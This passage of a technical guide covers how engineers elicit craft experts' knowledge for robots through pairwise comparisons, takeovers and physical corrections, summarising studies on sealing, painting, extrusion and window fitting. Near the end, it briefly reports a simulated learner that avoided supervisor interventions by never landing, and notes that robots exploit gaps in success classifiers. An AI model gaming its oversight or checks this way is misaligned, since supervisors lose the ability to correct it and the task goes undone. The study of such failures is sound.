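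The researchers turned the results into 11 statements about how the planners think, and the planner judged nine to be true and two false. One false statement was that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The original model had assumed that priorities stay the same throughout the plan. When the researchers let the weights differ between earlier and later parts, the results showed more attention to stock at the start, which agreed with the planner. Using a single set of weights for polishing similarly assumes that the polisher wants the same thing in the first pass as in the last.

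The other false statement was that planners balance gaps in production against stock levels. The planner said they almost never stop the plant on purpose. But the past plans contained a few short gaps, for reasons the researchers did not know, so the software could not give gaps a very large penalty. The result was a moderate preference instead of a near-absolute rule. The same could happen to a polisher's rule never to touch a threaded edge if a few recordings contain slips.

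One planner judged all the statements, and some, such as the wish to avoid downtime, would be easy to guess without any mathematics. The researchers also treated several planners as one person, so the weights may blend different priorities. But the planner's rejection of two statements exposed errors that a good fit to past plans could have hidden. An engineer can run the same check with a polisher by turning the inferred weights into plain sentences, such as "You would rather leave a faint scratch than bend the panel", and asking which are wrong.

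## Asking experts to compare results

A worker who cannot explain a technique, or demonstrate it through a robot's controls, can often judge what the robot produces. The simplest judgment to ask for is a pairwise comparison, in which the expert says which of two results is better. The robot does the physical work, and the engineer doesn't have to list features in advance. If a machine has only a handful of adjustable settings, a few dozen comparisons can be enough to find good values for them.

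### Why comparing is easier than scoring

An expert can say which of two results is better without using a scale, but scoring each result requires one. Suppose a robot lays a bead of sealant along a seam and the engineer asks the expert for a score out of 10. The expert has to decide how serious a ripple is compared with a thin spot, turn that judgment into a number, and use the same scale for the thirtieth bead as for the first. If the first bead gets an 8 and later ones are much better, the expert soon runs out of higher scores.

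In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) note that people can often easily tell whether a robot behaves as they want but find it difficult to give objective ratings. In their review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) also expect scoring to be much harder than comparing, though they do not measure the difference.

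However, each comparison provides little information. "Bead A is better" doesn't explain how much better it is or why. In a food-processing experiment in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025), operators combined fibre length, toughness and other qualities into one overall verdict. They didn't have to set weights, but the verdict alone could not show which quality had decided it. An engineer who also wants to write requirements should ask "What is wrong with the other one?" after each comparison.

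### How reliable one answer is

Experts sometimes pick the worse result, especially when the two are close. With only two options and β set to 1, the choice model used for inferring objectives becomes

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

The utilities u_A and u_B are numbers for how good the expert finds each result. If they are equal, the expert picks A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the expert picks A about 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 95 per cent for a difference of 3. Menn and colleagues use a slightly different curve, which assumes the expert's errors follow a bell-shaped distribution.

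Asking again helps. With p = 0.73, the majority of five independent answers is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 88 per cent.

One answer about two beads that differ twice as much is as reliable as repeated answers about a more similar pair, so it can be more efficient to compare clearly different beads.

The five answers are rarely independent. An expert who sees the same two beads again will probably remember the first answer, and five different experts may disagree because they have different standards. To get an independent second answer from the same expert, an engineer can lay new beads with the same settings, hide the labels and swap the beads' positions.

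### Searching for good settings

Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses the expert's earlier comparisons to choose each new trial. For a sealing robot, it would work like this:

1. The engineer chooses which settings to tune, such as the speed on straight lines and on curves, and sets a lower and an upper bound for each.
2. The robot lays two beads with different settings, usually chosen at random at first.
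3. The expert says which bead is better, and the software stores the answer with both sets of settings.
4. The software updates its model of the expert's preference. This is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give results of similar quality. For any settings within the bounds, including untried ones, it estimates the utility and how uncertain that estimate is.
5. A formula called an acquisition function uses these estimates to pick the next trial.
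6. The cycle repeats until the expert is satisfied or the budget runs out. The robot then uses the settings with the highest estimated utility.

The fifth step has to balance improving on good settings against exploring unfamiliar ones. One common acquisition function, known as EUBO, picks the pair with the highest expected value of the better result:

EUBO(A, B) = average of max(u_A, u_B).

For example, suppose the best bead so far has a utility of 5. The software predicts with high confidence that one new setting would give 5.2, and that another is equally likely to give 3 or 7. The better of the old and new beads would have a utility of 5.2 with the first setting and an average of 6 with the second, because the old bead can be kept if the new one is a 3. The software therefore tries the second setting, although that setting's own average is 5.

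The robot can make one new bead each time instead of two, and the expert can compare it with the previous bead or the best so far.

*How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of these algorithms involve no people. Instead of asking an expert, researchers score the results with a known formula and always choose the one with the better score. Such tests show whether an algorithm searches efficiently, but not whether it still works when an expert gets tired or cares about something the formula leaves out.

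### How GLISp differs

GLISp, an algorithm developed by Alberto Bemporad and Dario Piga, follows the same cycle but models the expert differently. Roveda, Maggioni and colleagues (2021) used it for sealing in *Pairwise Preferences-Based Optimization of a Path-Based Velocity Planner in Robotic Sealing Tasks*. Cella, Ristic and colleagues (2026) used it for painting in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives*.

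GLISp gives every combination of settings a score, with lower scores better. If the expert prefers A to B, the scores should satisfy

Ĵ(A) ≤ Ĵ(B) − σ + ε.

Ĵ is the estimated score, σ is the minimum gap between the scores of a better and a worse result, and ε is the slack, or how far the estimated scores may fall short of that gap. The software looks for scores that need as little slack as possible, with a small penalty to discourage extreme solutions.

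The slack lets the software keep searching when the expert's answers contradict each other. Suppose the expert prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can satisfy all three comparisons without slack, and adding the three inequalities shows that the total slack must be at least 3σ.

To choose the next trial, GLISp minimises

a(θ) = Ĵ(θ)/ΔĴ − δz(θ).

θ is a combination of settings, and ΔĴ is the range of estimated scores among the trials so far. The function z is zero at settings the robot has already tried and grows with distance from them, while δ determines how strongly the search favours unfamiliar settings.

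GLISp therefore explores based only on distance and does not calculate how likely the expert is to be wrong. It also lets the expert answer that two results are equally good, while standard preferential Bayesian optimisation requires the expert to pick one. Stenger and colleagues knew of no comparison between GLISp and recent preferential Bayesian methods, so an engineer has little reason to prefer either for its performance.

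### Tests with people

The table shows how researchers set up four tests in which people made the comparisons.

| Study | Settings tuned | Trials per search | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roveda and colleagues, sealing | Seven speeds and an acceleration limit | 20 | An "expert operator" |
| De Witte and colleagues, pushing a block | Four time constants of the robot's controller | 30, in 15 pairs | An "expert" |
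| Erarslan and colleagues, food extrusion | Temperature, water feed and screw speed | 30 | Three qualified operators |
| Cella and colleagues, painting | Duration, responsiveness and how much the robot amplified hand rotations | 15 | 15 master's and PhD students |

In the sealing study, a robot arm with a sealing gun followed a path of straight lines and curves of varying tightness. If it moved too slowly, material piled up, and if it moved too fast, the bead became thin. The operator first compared five beads made with random settings, then compared each new bead with the best so far. The operator also marked every bead acceptable or unacceptable on six points, such as vibration and evenness on tight curves. The software then penalised settings if their estimated chance of being acceptable was below 50 per cent on any of these points.

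The nineteenth bead was the best. The researchers measured its thickness at 60 points, using the nozzle's 5 mm diameter as the reference. The thickness averaged 4.7 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm. Manual tuning had taken 30 trials to reach acceptable quality and gave an average of 3.5 mm, with a standard deviation of 1.4 mm. A robot that copied an operator's demonstration did slightly worse than manual tuning.

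The software never received these measurements, so they are good independent evidence that the operator's comparisons led to a more even bead. But this was a single search, and Roveda and colleagues do not describe the operator's experience. They also tuned the settings by hand before the search, so if the operator took part in that tuning, they may already have learned what to look for.

De Witte and colleagues had a robot push a square block to a target. They ran three algorithms three times each, with 135 comparisons in total. One of the first pushes took about 20 seconds, and the best took about 6.

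The expert had also written a cost function, a formula for what makes a push bad:

J = a₁ × time + a₂ × distance from the target + a₃ × abrupt sideways movement.

The original weights were 0.1 for time, 1 for accuracy and 1 for smoothness. The expert's choices showed much more concern for accuracy and smoothness than these weights implied, so the researchers changed them to 0.035, 7.5 and 11. Relative to time, this raised the weight on accuracy about 21-fold and the weight on smoothness about 31-fold. Even with the new weights, the expert sometimes preferred the push with the higher cost.

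The researchers next trained a preference model on all the comparisons and used it as a new cost function. It matched the expert's decisions better than the formula did, partly because it was more flexible and had learned from those same decisions. An automatic search using the model found settings that the expert also judged to be good, which is stronger evidence for the model.

The two cost functions also scored one push differently. The push was slow and needed a large correction at the end. The learned model scored it badly, but the expert's formula scored it fairly well because it had no penalty for such a correction. An engineer could look for other specification gaps like this one by examining results that a written objective and a learned one score differently.

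A limitation of the learned model is that it predicts preference from the controller's settings, not from what happens to the block. If the block became heavier, the same settings would produce a different push and the expert would have to make new comparisons. An objective that scores the result would not have this problem.

### Three operators and three answers

The extrusion study describes its experts better than the other three studies do, although it did not involve a robot. Operators at VTT, a Finnish research institute, used a machine that turns pea and hemp protein into a fibrous meat substitute. The three judges already worked with extrusion, but their experience in optimisation and with this machine ranged from novice to expert. The novice had technical help but made all the decisions.

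A fourth operator made 15 initial samples, which the team froze and later reheated for the judges. Each judge then ran 15 more trials, comparing every sample with the previous one while it was still warm. The three searches ended with three different settings. One judge strongly preferred a high water content, while another found two distinct settings acceptable.

All three experts were satisfied with the result. Each then tried one to four other settings, using any method they liked, and none found a better one. This shows the method is practical, but they made too few attempts, after a long session, to establish that the settings were the best possible. Erarslan and colleagues did not compare the method with ordinary tuning.

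Pooling the operators' answers has the same drawback as pooling their demonstrations if the factory wants a single standard. The engineer can instead make a sample with each operator's final settings and have someone who knows the customer's requirements choose among the samples.

### Painting with a robot assistant

Cella and colleagues used comparisons to tune how a robot helps a person. The robot held a curved part with a surface of about one square metre and turned it in response to the person's hand while the person painted. The participants were students with an average age of 25 who used food colouring instead of paint.

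The spread of sideways hand positions fell for everyone, by 29 to 73 per cent, compared with painting a part that the robot held still. The spread of hand heights fell by about 31 per cent on average, although it grew by 25 and 13 per cent for two participants, who both kept their hands below shoulder height. The preferred duration ranged from about 14 to 50 seconds, so one setting would not have suited everybody.

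It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the comparisons. A robot that turns the part can reduce hand movement even with mediocre settings, and the researchers did not measure that case separately. The study also provides little evidence about how painters judge a finish, since the participants were not painters and chose the robot behaviour they preferred to work with. A professional painter might accept more arm movement for a better coat.

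### When two results look the same

An expert may find two beads equally good, or bad in different ways. If the engineer insists on a choice, the expert may guess, and the software will treat the guess as a real preference. Erarslan and colleagues let the operators answer "the same", and each operator did so two to four times.

Their model assumes that the expert notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold γ (gamma):

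P(same) = Φ((γ − Δ)/(√2 σ)) − Φ((−γ − Δ)/(√2 σ)).

Here Δ is the true difference in utility, σ is the size of the expert's random errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. If γ and σ are both 0.04 and the results are equally good, the expert says "the same" about 52 per cent of the time. If the results differ in utility by 0.1, the expert says "the same" 14 per cent of the time and picks the better result 86 per cent of the time.

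The software learns γ from the answers and can then avoid comparisons that the expert probably couldn't decide. In simulations with the threshold set at 0.04, this method found better settings on average than methods that forced a choice, on all seven test problems. When the simulated expert could always tell the results apart, an existing method did better. The engineer should still ask what the expert means by "the same", because two unacceptable beads may need different remedies.

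### Fatigue and changing standards

People tire of comparing results. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot moving cans. This took only 15 minutes on average, but several participants found it boring or exhausting, and one called it "incredibly tedious". Most knew little about robots, and a skilled worker who cares about the result might last longer. But physical trials are slower. In the extrusion study, each sample took 5 to 10 minutes to make and about as long to judge, so 15 rounds would take roughly 2.5 to 5 hours.

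Standards can also change as people see more results. One of Lyu and colleagues' participants thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, believing it could not pick up a fallen one. After seeing the robot do so, the participant cared less about collisions. An expert new to a robot could easily make the same kind of discovery. Beginning with pairs that differ widely helps because the expert sees the range of results early. Lyu and colleagues built this into their labelling software.

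The software also highlighted differences between videos and repeated an earlier pair after about every ten new pairs. In a test, 42 people each compared 105 pairs. Those who used the software were more consistent than those who used an ordinary display, but they took longer.

An expert may change an answer even when their standards stay the same. Under the two-option formula, an expert with fixed standards who judges the same pair twice will give different answers about 39 per cent of the time if the utility difference is 1, but only 9 per cent of the time if it is 3. The engineer should therefore repeat pairs that seemed clear the first time. If several of those answers change, the engineer can ask what the expert now cares about and give less weight to the older comparisons.

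De Witte and colleagues thought the expert might care about different things early and late in a search. They looked for this change in their block-pushing data but found no clear pattern.

### The cost of spoiled parts

Finding good settings requires trying some bad ones, and in a factory each bad one may ruin a part. De Witte and colleagues therefore recommend counting trials instead of comparisons when judging an algorithm. With 30 parts, an engineer gets 15 comparisons if both parts in each pair are new, 29 if the expert compares each part with the previous one, and 135 if the expert compares each part with up to five earlier ones.

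The best choice of comparisons depends on the relative cost of making and judging a part. In simulations by Erarslan and colleagues, comparing each part with the previous one worked best when the two costs were similar. When production cost much more, comparing each new part with several old ones worked better. This is practical for painted panels, which can be stored, but not for the meat substitute, which the operators had to judge warm.

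Some trials fail so badly that there is nothing to compare. Menn and colleagues let the user report such a trial, or one whose result they strongly dislike, as a crash. The software then ranks each crash below every successful trial. With 3 crashes and 10 successes, this adds 30 comparisons without asking the user to make them. On artificial test problems, their method led to 63 per cent fewer crashes than a standard method.

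Crash reports cannot replace hard safety limits on trials, because the software learns only after something has gone wrong. When operators in the extrusion study expected a blockage, they stopped the run and marked the new settings as worse. A sealing operator could similarly stop the gun when the bead starts to pile up.

If the search keeps proposing a value at the limit of its allowed range, the best setting may lie outside that range. De Witte and colleagues saw searches get stuck at a limit. The engineer can widen the range if the limit was only a guess, but should keep the limit if it protects the machine or the part.

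### Faults the expert cannot see

Experts can compare only what they perceive. Lyu and colleagues' participants could not see contact force on video, and one missed a small collision. A finished part can also hide faults: a bead may look even but bond poorly to the metal, and a coat of paint may hide a badly prepared surface. A search that relies on appearance can move towards settings that produce these faults, because the expert has no reason to reject the results.

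Experts can judge more when they can handle the part, watch the robot work and listen to it. The engineer needs a measurement to detect faults that no one can perceive. After a sealing trial, the engineer could cut through a sample bead, pull it off the metal and show the expert the result before asking for a verdict. Destroying every sample would be expensive, but testing the leading candidates and a few rejected ones would show whether beads that look good also bond well. Any candidate that fails the test should count as a failure, even if the expert likes how it looks.

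### Starting from the operator's guess

An operator who has some idea of the right settings can save the robot many trials. Mayr, Hvarfner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Skill-based Industrial Robot Tasks with User Priors*, asked an expert operator to guess which values would work well for each setting. The software represented each guess as a bell curve within the allowed range. At first it searched more heavily where the operator expected good values, though it could still try others, and it relied less on the guesses as results came in.

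This study used measured objectives, such as speed and force, so nobody compared results. The researchers tested the method on a real robot doing two jobs, inserting a peg into a hole and moving around an obstacle. With the operator's guesses, the robot needed less than 30 per cent of the trials to match the final performance of a search without them. It also applied 47 per cent less force on average during the peg job. In the obstacle job, collisions made operators step in about 11 times per search, compared with 24 without the guesses. Each figure comes from only four searches.

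The method depends on the quality of the guess. When the researchers deliberately pointed the software at bad settings in simulation, learning generally got worse, though it recovered quickly on the easiest job. Good guesses did not help with that job, because an ordinary search already solved it well.

Guessing good settings takes different knowledge from comparing results. A sealing operator may know that the gun should slow to about 30 mm/s on a tight curve, but not what value to give a controller's time constant. Menn and colleagues point out that people who can readily judge a robot's behaviour may struggle to suggest good values when there are many settings. An engineer can ask for guesses about the familiar settings and leave the others to the search.

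If the operator has a strong opinion about which settings are best, the engineer can include those settings in the first trials, along with several random ones. The operator should then compare the results without knowing which settings produced them. If the operator prefers the results from the random settings, the engineer can drop the suggested ones before they misdirect the search.

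## Learning from corrections during operation

A robot trained on good demonstrations still makes mistakes when it runs. An expert watching it can correct them, and the corrections can reveal knowledge that interviews and recordings missed, because the robot reaches states the expert would never have entered. For example, a polisher keeps the pad flat out of habit, so ordinary recordings do not show what to do once the pad has tilted and is digging in near an edge, and an interviewer may not think to ask. When the robot tilts the pad, the polisher sees or hears that something is wrong and usually knows how to fix it.

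Staged recoveries cover only the mistakes that people think of in advance. A running robot adds others, especially on long jobs, where its small errors compound. Engineers can use the expert's corrections in several ways:

| Method | What the system records | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The states the robot reaches, and the action the expert would have taken in each | The policy |
| HG-DAgger | The expert's actions during takeovers, and how unsure the policy was when each began | The policy, and a warning threshold |
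| HIL-SERL | All actions by the robot and the expert, and whether the attempt succeeded | An estimate of how good each action is, and the policy |
| Physical correction | The force of a push on the arm | The weights of the objective, and then the planned path |

### Labelling the robot's mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

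1. The expert demonstrates the job, and the software trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs the policy while the software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The software adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in testing.

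Ross and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that it reaches itself. Over T steps, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most

u × T × ε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the job if the expert does the rest. With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the limit is 1. For a policy with the same error rate measured only in the expert's states, the corresponding limit is T²ε, or 40.

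The guarantee is weaker for irreversible mistakes. If a polisher can buff out a mark in a few strokes, u is small, but if one bad stroke cuts through a coating, u is the cost of the part. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the improved limits depend on the policy being able to match the expert in the states it visits, and do not guarantee performance with limited data.

The third step is also awkward for craft work because a polisher would have to look at a recorded state and name a force and direction without feeling the surface or seeing the effect of the answer. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need this feedback to perform well. If the system instead alternates control between the person and the policy, the controls seem to lag and the person may start to overcorrect.

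### Letting the expert take over

In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the expert watches the robot, takes full control when it enters an unsafe state, and returns control to the policy once the robot is back in a safe state. The software adds only the expert's actions during these takeovers to the training data, and after each round it retrains the policy on all the data collected so far.

The policy consists of several neural networks trained on the same task. When their proposed actions differ widely, the policy is probably in an unfamiliar state. The software logs this disagreement, called doubt, at the start of each takeover. It then sets a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the log, because the policies in use during later takeovers are closest to the final one.

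Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each policy they compared had started from 10,000 recorded actions. The behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers warn that there was too little driving for firm conclusions. In a larger set of simulations, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in a state with doubt above the threshold than when it started below it.

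A polishing robot could use such a threshold to stop and call the polisher. It would miss some problems, such as a hidden pore in a familiar-looking part, which would raise no doubt. The researchers also consider HG-DAgger unsuitable where the expert cannot spot danger and react quickly. A polisher may have time to stop a slow drift towards an edge, but a spinning wheel that catches the edge can ruin the part before the polisher can react.

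### Combining takeovers with trial and error

A policy that only copies corrections cannot outperform the person who gives them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which combines human corrections with reinforcement learning to address this limit. The robot practises on the real job, and an operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake.

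The software keeps two stores of data, one that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and one that records practice. The operator's actions during takeovers go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. Each update draws equally from the two stores, so the human examples have much more weight in training than their share of the data.

The software uses this data to learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. It adjusts the values until they roughly satisfy

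Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 before that. With γ = 0.99, an action that completes the task has a value of 1, a good action 10 steps earlier has a value of about 0.90, and one 100 steps earlier about 0.37. The software then changes the policy to favour actions with higher values, so the robot learns which early movements lead to success and learns to complete the task quickly.

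In tests on assembly jobs, the robot trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of almost every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers, succeeded in 29 per cent of trials at inserting a memory card, 41 per cent at fitting a car dashboard panel and 95 per cent at pressing a cable into a clip. Extra demonstrations did not make up for removing the takeovers from HIL-SERL. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, its success rate fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and zero for the dashboard.

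A trained image classifier decides whether the robot has succeeded. The researchers typically trained one on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. This works when the camera can see the result, such as a card in its slot. For polishing, the classifier would have to recognise a good finish, and the robot would exploit anything the classifier overlooked. If a polisher slows down near edges to avoid heat damage that the camera cannot see, the robot will learn to go faster there.

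Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the job. The software may then give high values to the states before the takeover, although the robot could not have succeeded from those states on its own. Short, specific corrections worked better, with the robot left to explore between them.

Researchers have since extended this approach, including to large general-purpose robot models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes these methods for having the robot learn a whole task by reinforcement learning instead of dividing it into stages. For a tap, it might be enough to use takeovers for the scratched edge and let an ordinary program move the robot between parts.

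### Changing the objective with a push

An expert standing next to a robot can also correct it by pushing its arm. Most robots that allow this treat the push as a disturbance. They give way, then return to the original path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again at the next obstacle.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats a person's push on the robot as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. The software bends the planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted. It then compares the feature totals of the two paths and changes the weights by the same rule that the Delft researchers used for whole demonstrations.

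The robot replans the rest of the job with the new weights while moving. Suppose a polishing robot passes too close to a clamp. Its weight on clearance is 0.2, the step size α is 0.1, and a push raises the clearance total from 3 to 5. The new weight is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, so the robot will also keep farther from the next clamp.

A push can change more than the person intended. If the same push also tilts the pad, raising the tilt total from 1 to 1.5, the weight on tilt rises by 0.05 and the robot will prefer a little more tilt. To prevent this, the software can update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In simulations with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a later test with people, this method learned more accurate weights when two features were wrong, but updating every feature gave a better estimate of the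 height when only the height above the table was wrong.

Successive corrections may also be related. A polisher might push the robot's pad away from a clamp and then straighten the pad, and a robot that interprets each push separately could misinterpret either one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from the whole sequence.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the basic method on a robot carrying a cup, which had to stay upright, low or away from a laptop, depending on the task. They used less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot than with one that did not learn from pushes. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but found it no more predictable. Because the researchers chose the objective and showed everyone the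 desired path, the study shows only that people can convey a known objective by pushing. It did not test whether pushing can reveal an objective that people cannot describe.

### Fitting windows with an installer's help

A McGill University study, *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used takeovers to train a robot to fit a prefabricated window, half a metre square, into an opening with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The job depends heavily on knowing how to recover, because a slight misalignment can jam the panel. Skilled installers free it by pulling back, turning it a little and trying again, but how far they pull back and which way they turn it depend on how it got stuck.

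All the work took place in a computer simulation. One person, whom the researchers call a "skilled operator", used a 3D mouse to record 50 demonstrations and later made all the takeovers. The researchers do not describe this person's experience of fitting real windows.

Training had three stages. The software first learned from the demonstrations. The robot then practised for 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes at ten steps a second, while the software collected data without changing the policy. This warm-up was meant to keep the first updates from relying too much on the demonstrations. For the rest of a three-hour session, the software learned from both practice and takeovers. The policy planned ten actions at a time, or one second of motion, so that it could learn a recovery as one continuous movement.

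The robot earned a reward only when the window was seated, meaning its centre was within 2 mm of the target, its face was roughly parallel to the wall, and it was almost still. Neither the reward nor the final test measured contact force, and the simulated window could not crack, so a robot that forced the window into place would have passed even if the same force would have cracked a real one.

The researchers tested the method with the window starting either in a rack, which held it in nearly the same place each time, or at a random position on the ground. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 100 attempts without human help and how long the operator had controlled it during training.

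| Version | Rack: success | Rack: takeover time | Ground: success | Ground: takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 12 min | 100% | 15 min |
| No takeovers | 87% | 0 | 76% | 0 |
| No warm-up | 90% | 40 min | 89% | 28 min |
| One action at a time, with takeovers | 53% | 17 min | 56% | 35 min |
| One action at a time, no takeovers | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Pretrained, then no further learning | 85% | 0 | 87% | 0 |
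| Demonstrations copied, no practice | 78% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| HIL-SERL | 92% | 20 min | 82% | 26 min |

A separate imitation method reached success rates of 62 and 36 per cent, and standard reinforcement learning without takeovers never succeeded. The complete method first held a rate of at least 95 per cent after about half an hour from the rack and an hour and a half from the ground.

Practice without takeovers added little. When the robot had to pick the window up from the ground, the version that practised alone for the full session succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts, compared with 87 per cent for the version that stopped learning after pretraining. The version that practised alone picked up the window in 94 of 100 attempts and got it into the opening each time, but seated only 81 per cent of those windows. The version trained with takeovers seated every window it got into the opening.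 The corrections seem to have taught the robot what to do when the window got stuck, which the 50 demonstrations had not fully covered.

The takeovers were not enough by themselves. Even with them, a policy that chose one action at a time succeeded in little more than half of its attempts. An expert's correction may make sense only as a series of actions over several seconds, and the policy has to be able to represent that series.

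The 12 to 15 minutes count only the time the operator was in control. Somebody also had to record the demonstrations beforehand and watch for trouble during the three-hour session. That is still a modest amount of work if the robot then fits hundreds of windows. The trained policies also worked on three window sizes not used in training, succeeding in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts.

The result does not show that the robot could fit a real window. The simulation left out crushed wood, sealant, worn surfaces and leaking suction cups, all of which could change how a panel sticks. The researchers reported only one training session per version, and an operator's tiredness and timing vary between sessions, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance. They also tested only one operator, so it is unknown whether another installer's takeovers would have worked as well.

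The operator also judged the work only from the camera images and position data that the policy received. This avoided judging the robot on information it lacked, but it also excluded anything an installer can tell from how a jammed frame feels.

### What a takeover means

A polisher who lifts the robot's pad off a tap may be preventing an accident, avoiding a poor finish or following a personal preference for another stroke. The movement can look the same in all three cases, but the engineer should treat them differently. A danger calls for a constraint, while a quality problem may belong in the objective or the acceptance test. A personal preference usually belongs in neither, because a robot that copies it has less freedom to find a better method.

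Besides taking over for safety, the McGill operator also made a few "coverage interventions" to show the robot rare situations under controlled conditions. An engineer who assumed every takeover was a sign of danger would misinterpret these.

A late takeover causes a different problem. Suppose the pad starts to tilt, leaves a mark one second later, and the polisher takes over half a second after that. HG-DAgger stores only what the polisher does after taking over. This shows the robot how to level a tilted pad but not how to keep it level, so the robot may continue to mark parts before correcting the tilt. The polisher can help by reviewing the recording, identifying when the tilt began, and demonstrating the job from that point.

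Software can also learn to prevent takeovers by counting each one as a penalty, which lowers the value of the actions that led up to it. The risk is that it may avoid takeovers by not doing the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated spacecraft. A supervisor stopped the craft whenever it came down too fast near the ground, and the software learned to avoid being stopped by never landing. A polishing robot could likewise avoid every takeover by keeping the pad off the metal. The paper proposes penalising takeovers while keeping the new policy close to the original one, which already contains some knowledge of the task. In the paper's tests, this led to more consistent improvement than training only to avoid takeovers, particularly when takeovers were rare or gave little information about the task.

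### What silence means

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that an expert who does not step in is also giving information, because the robot's actions must have been good enough. Their model gives the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover) = Φ(Q_expert − Q_robot − c).

Q_expert is the value of what the expert would do, Q_robot is the value of what the expert thinks the robot is about to do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for answers of "the same". If the expert's action would be better by 2 and c is 1, the expert takes over 84 per cent of the time. If c is 3, perhaps because the controls are across the room, the expert takes over only 16 per cent of the time. The robot's action is equally bad in both cases, so not taking over is better evidence of approval when taking over is easy.

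In four simulated tasks, a policy trained with this model did at least as well as the alternatives. However, the simulated experts used the same model to decide when to intervene, which favours the method. Real experts may also stay silent for reasons the model leaves out. At McGill, the operator deliberately let mildly inefficient movements pass, and the researchers say fatigue and drifting responses could affect a session.

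Some faults become visible only after the expert's chance to correct them has passed. Haze, for example, may appear only after someone wipes off the polishing compound. The engineer should therefore wait until the part passes its acceptance test before using uncorrected work as a good example. To check whether the expert is paying attention, the engineer can occasionally have the robot make a known, harmless mistake on a scrap part and see whether the expert reacts.

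*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people who correct a robot expect it not to repeat the mistake. If the software retrains only overnight, the robot will repeat the mistake all day, and the polisher may stop correcting it. The review adds that when a robot learns from many corrections at once, people cannot easily tell which one changed its behaviour. The engineer can at least tell the expert when the next update is due and show what changed afterwards.

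### A record for each correction

The McGill system logged the time and the actions of each takeover, which is enough to train a policy. To write a requirement, the engineer also needs to know why the expert acted. A short record can hold both:

| What to record | A quality correction | A style correction |
|---|---|---|
| State | Second pass, 5 mm from the edge, 12 N, pad tilted 6° | First pass, middle of a flat face, 10 N, pad level |
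| Cue noticed | "The sound went up" | None |
| Reason | The pad was about to round off the edge | "I always go left to right" |
| Change made | Levelled the pad and reduced the force to 6 N | Reversed the stroke |

The robot can automatically log the state and the change, including the few seconds before the takeover. The expert supplies the cue and the reason, preferably in a spoken note right after the correction. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, since a forced explanation may be wrong. If several unexplained corrections occur in similar states, the engineer can look for a common cause in the sensor data.

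In the example, the engineer could respond to the quality correction by limiting tilt near edges and perhaps adding a microphone to the robot. The engineer can test the style correction by polishing one part in each direction and asking the polisher to compare them without knowing which is which. If the polisher reliably prefers the left-to-right part, the habit has a purpose that the polisher could not explain, and the engineer should identify that purpose before letting the robot ignore the habit.

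## Writing the specification and its acceptance tests

The engineer has to turn the findings from the interviews, recordings, comparisons and corrections into a specification. Experts can decide most of its contents, but the limits that protect people from the robot come from safety standards and the law.

### Splitting the job into checkable steps

A task hierarchy divides the job according to what the worker does. In a specification, each step should also end in a state that a person or a sensor can check. For example, "Polish the neck carefully" doesn't specify such a state, so it could be rewritten as "Remove the scratches from the neck", which can be checked if the polisher and the engineer agree on what counts as a scratch.

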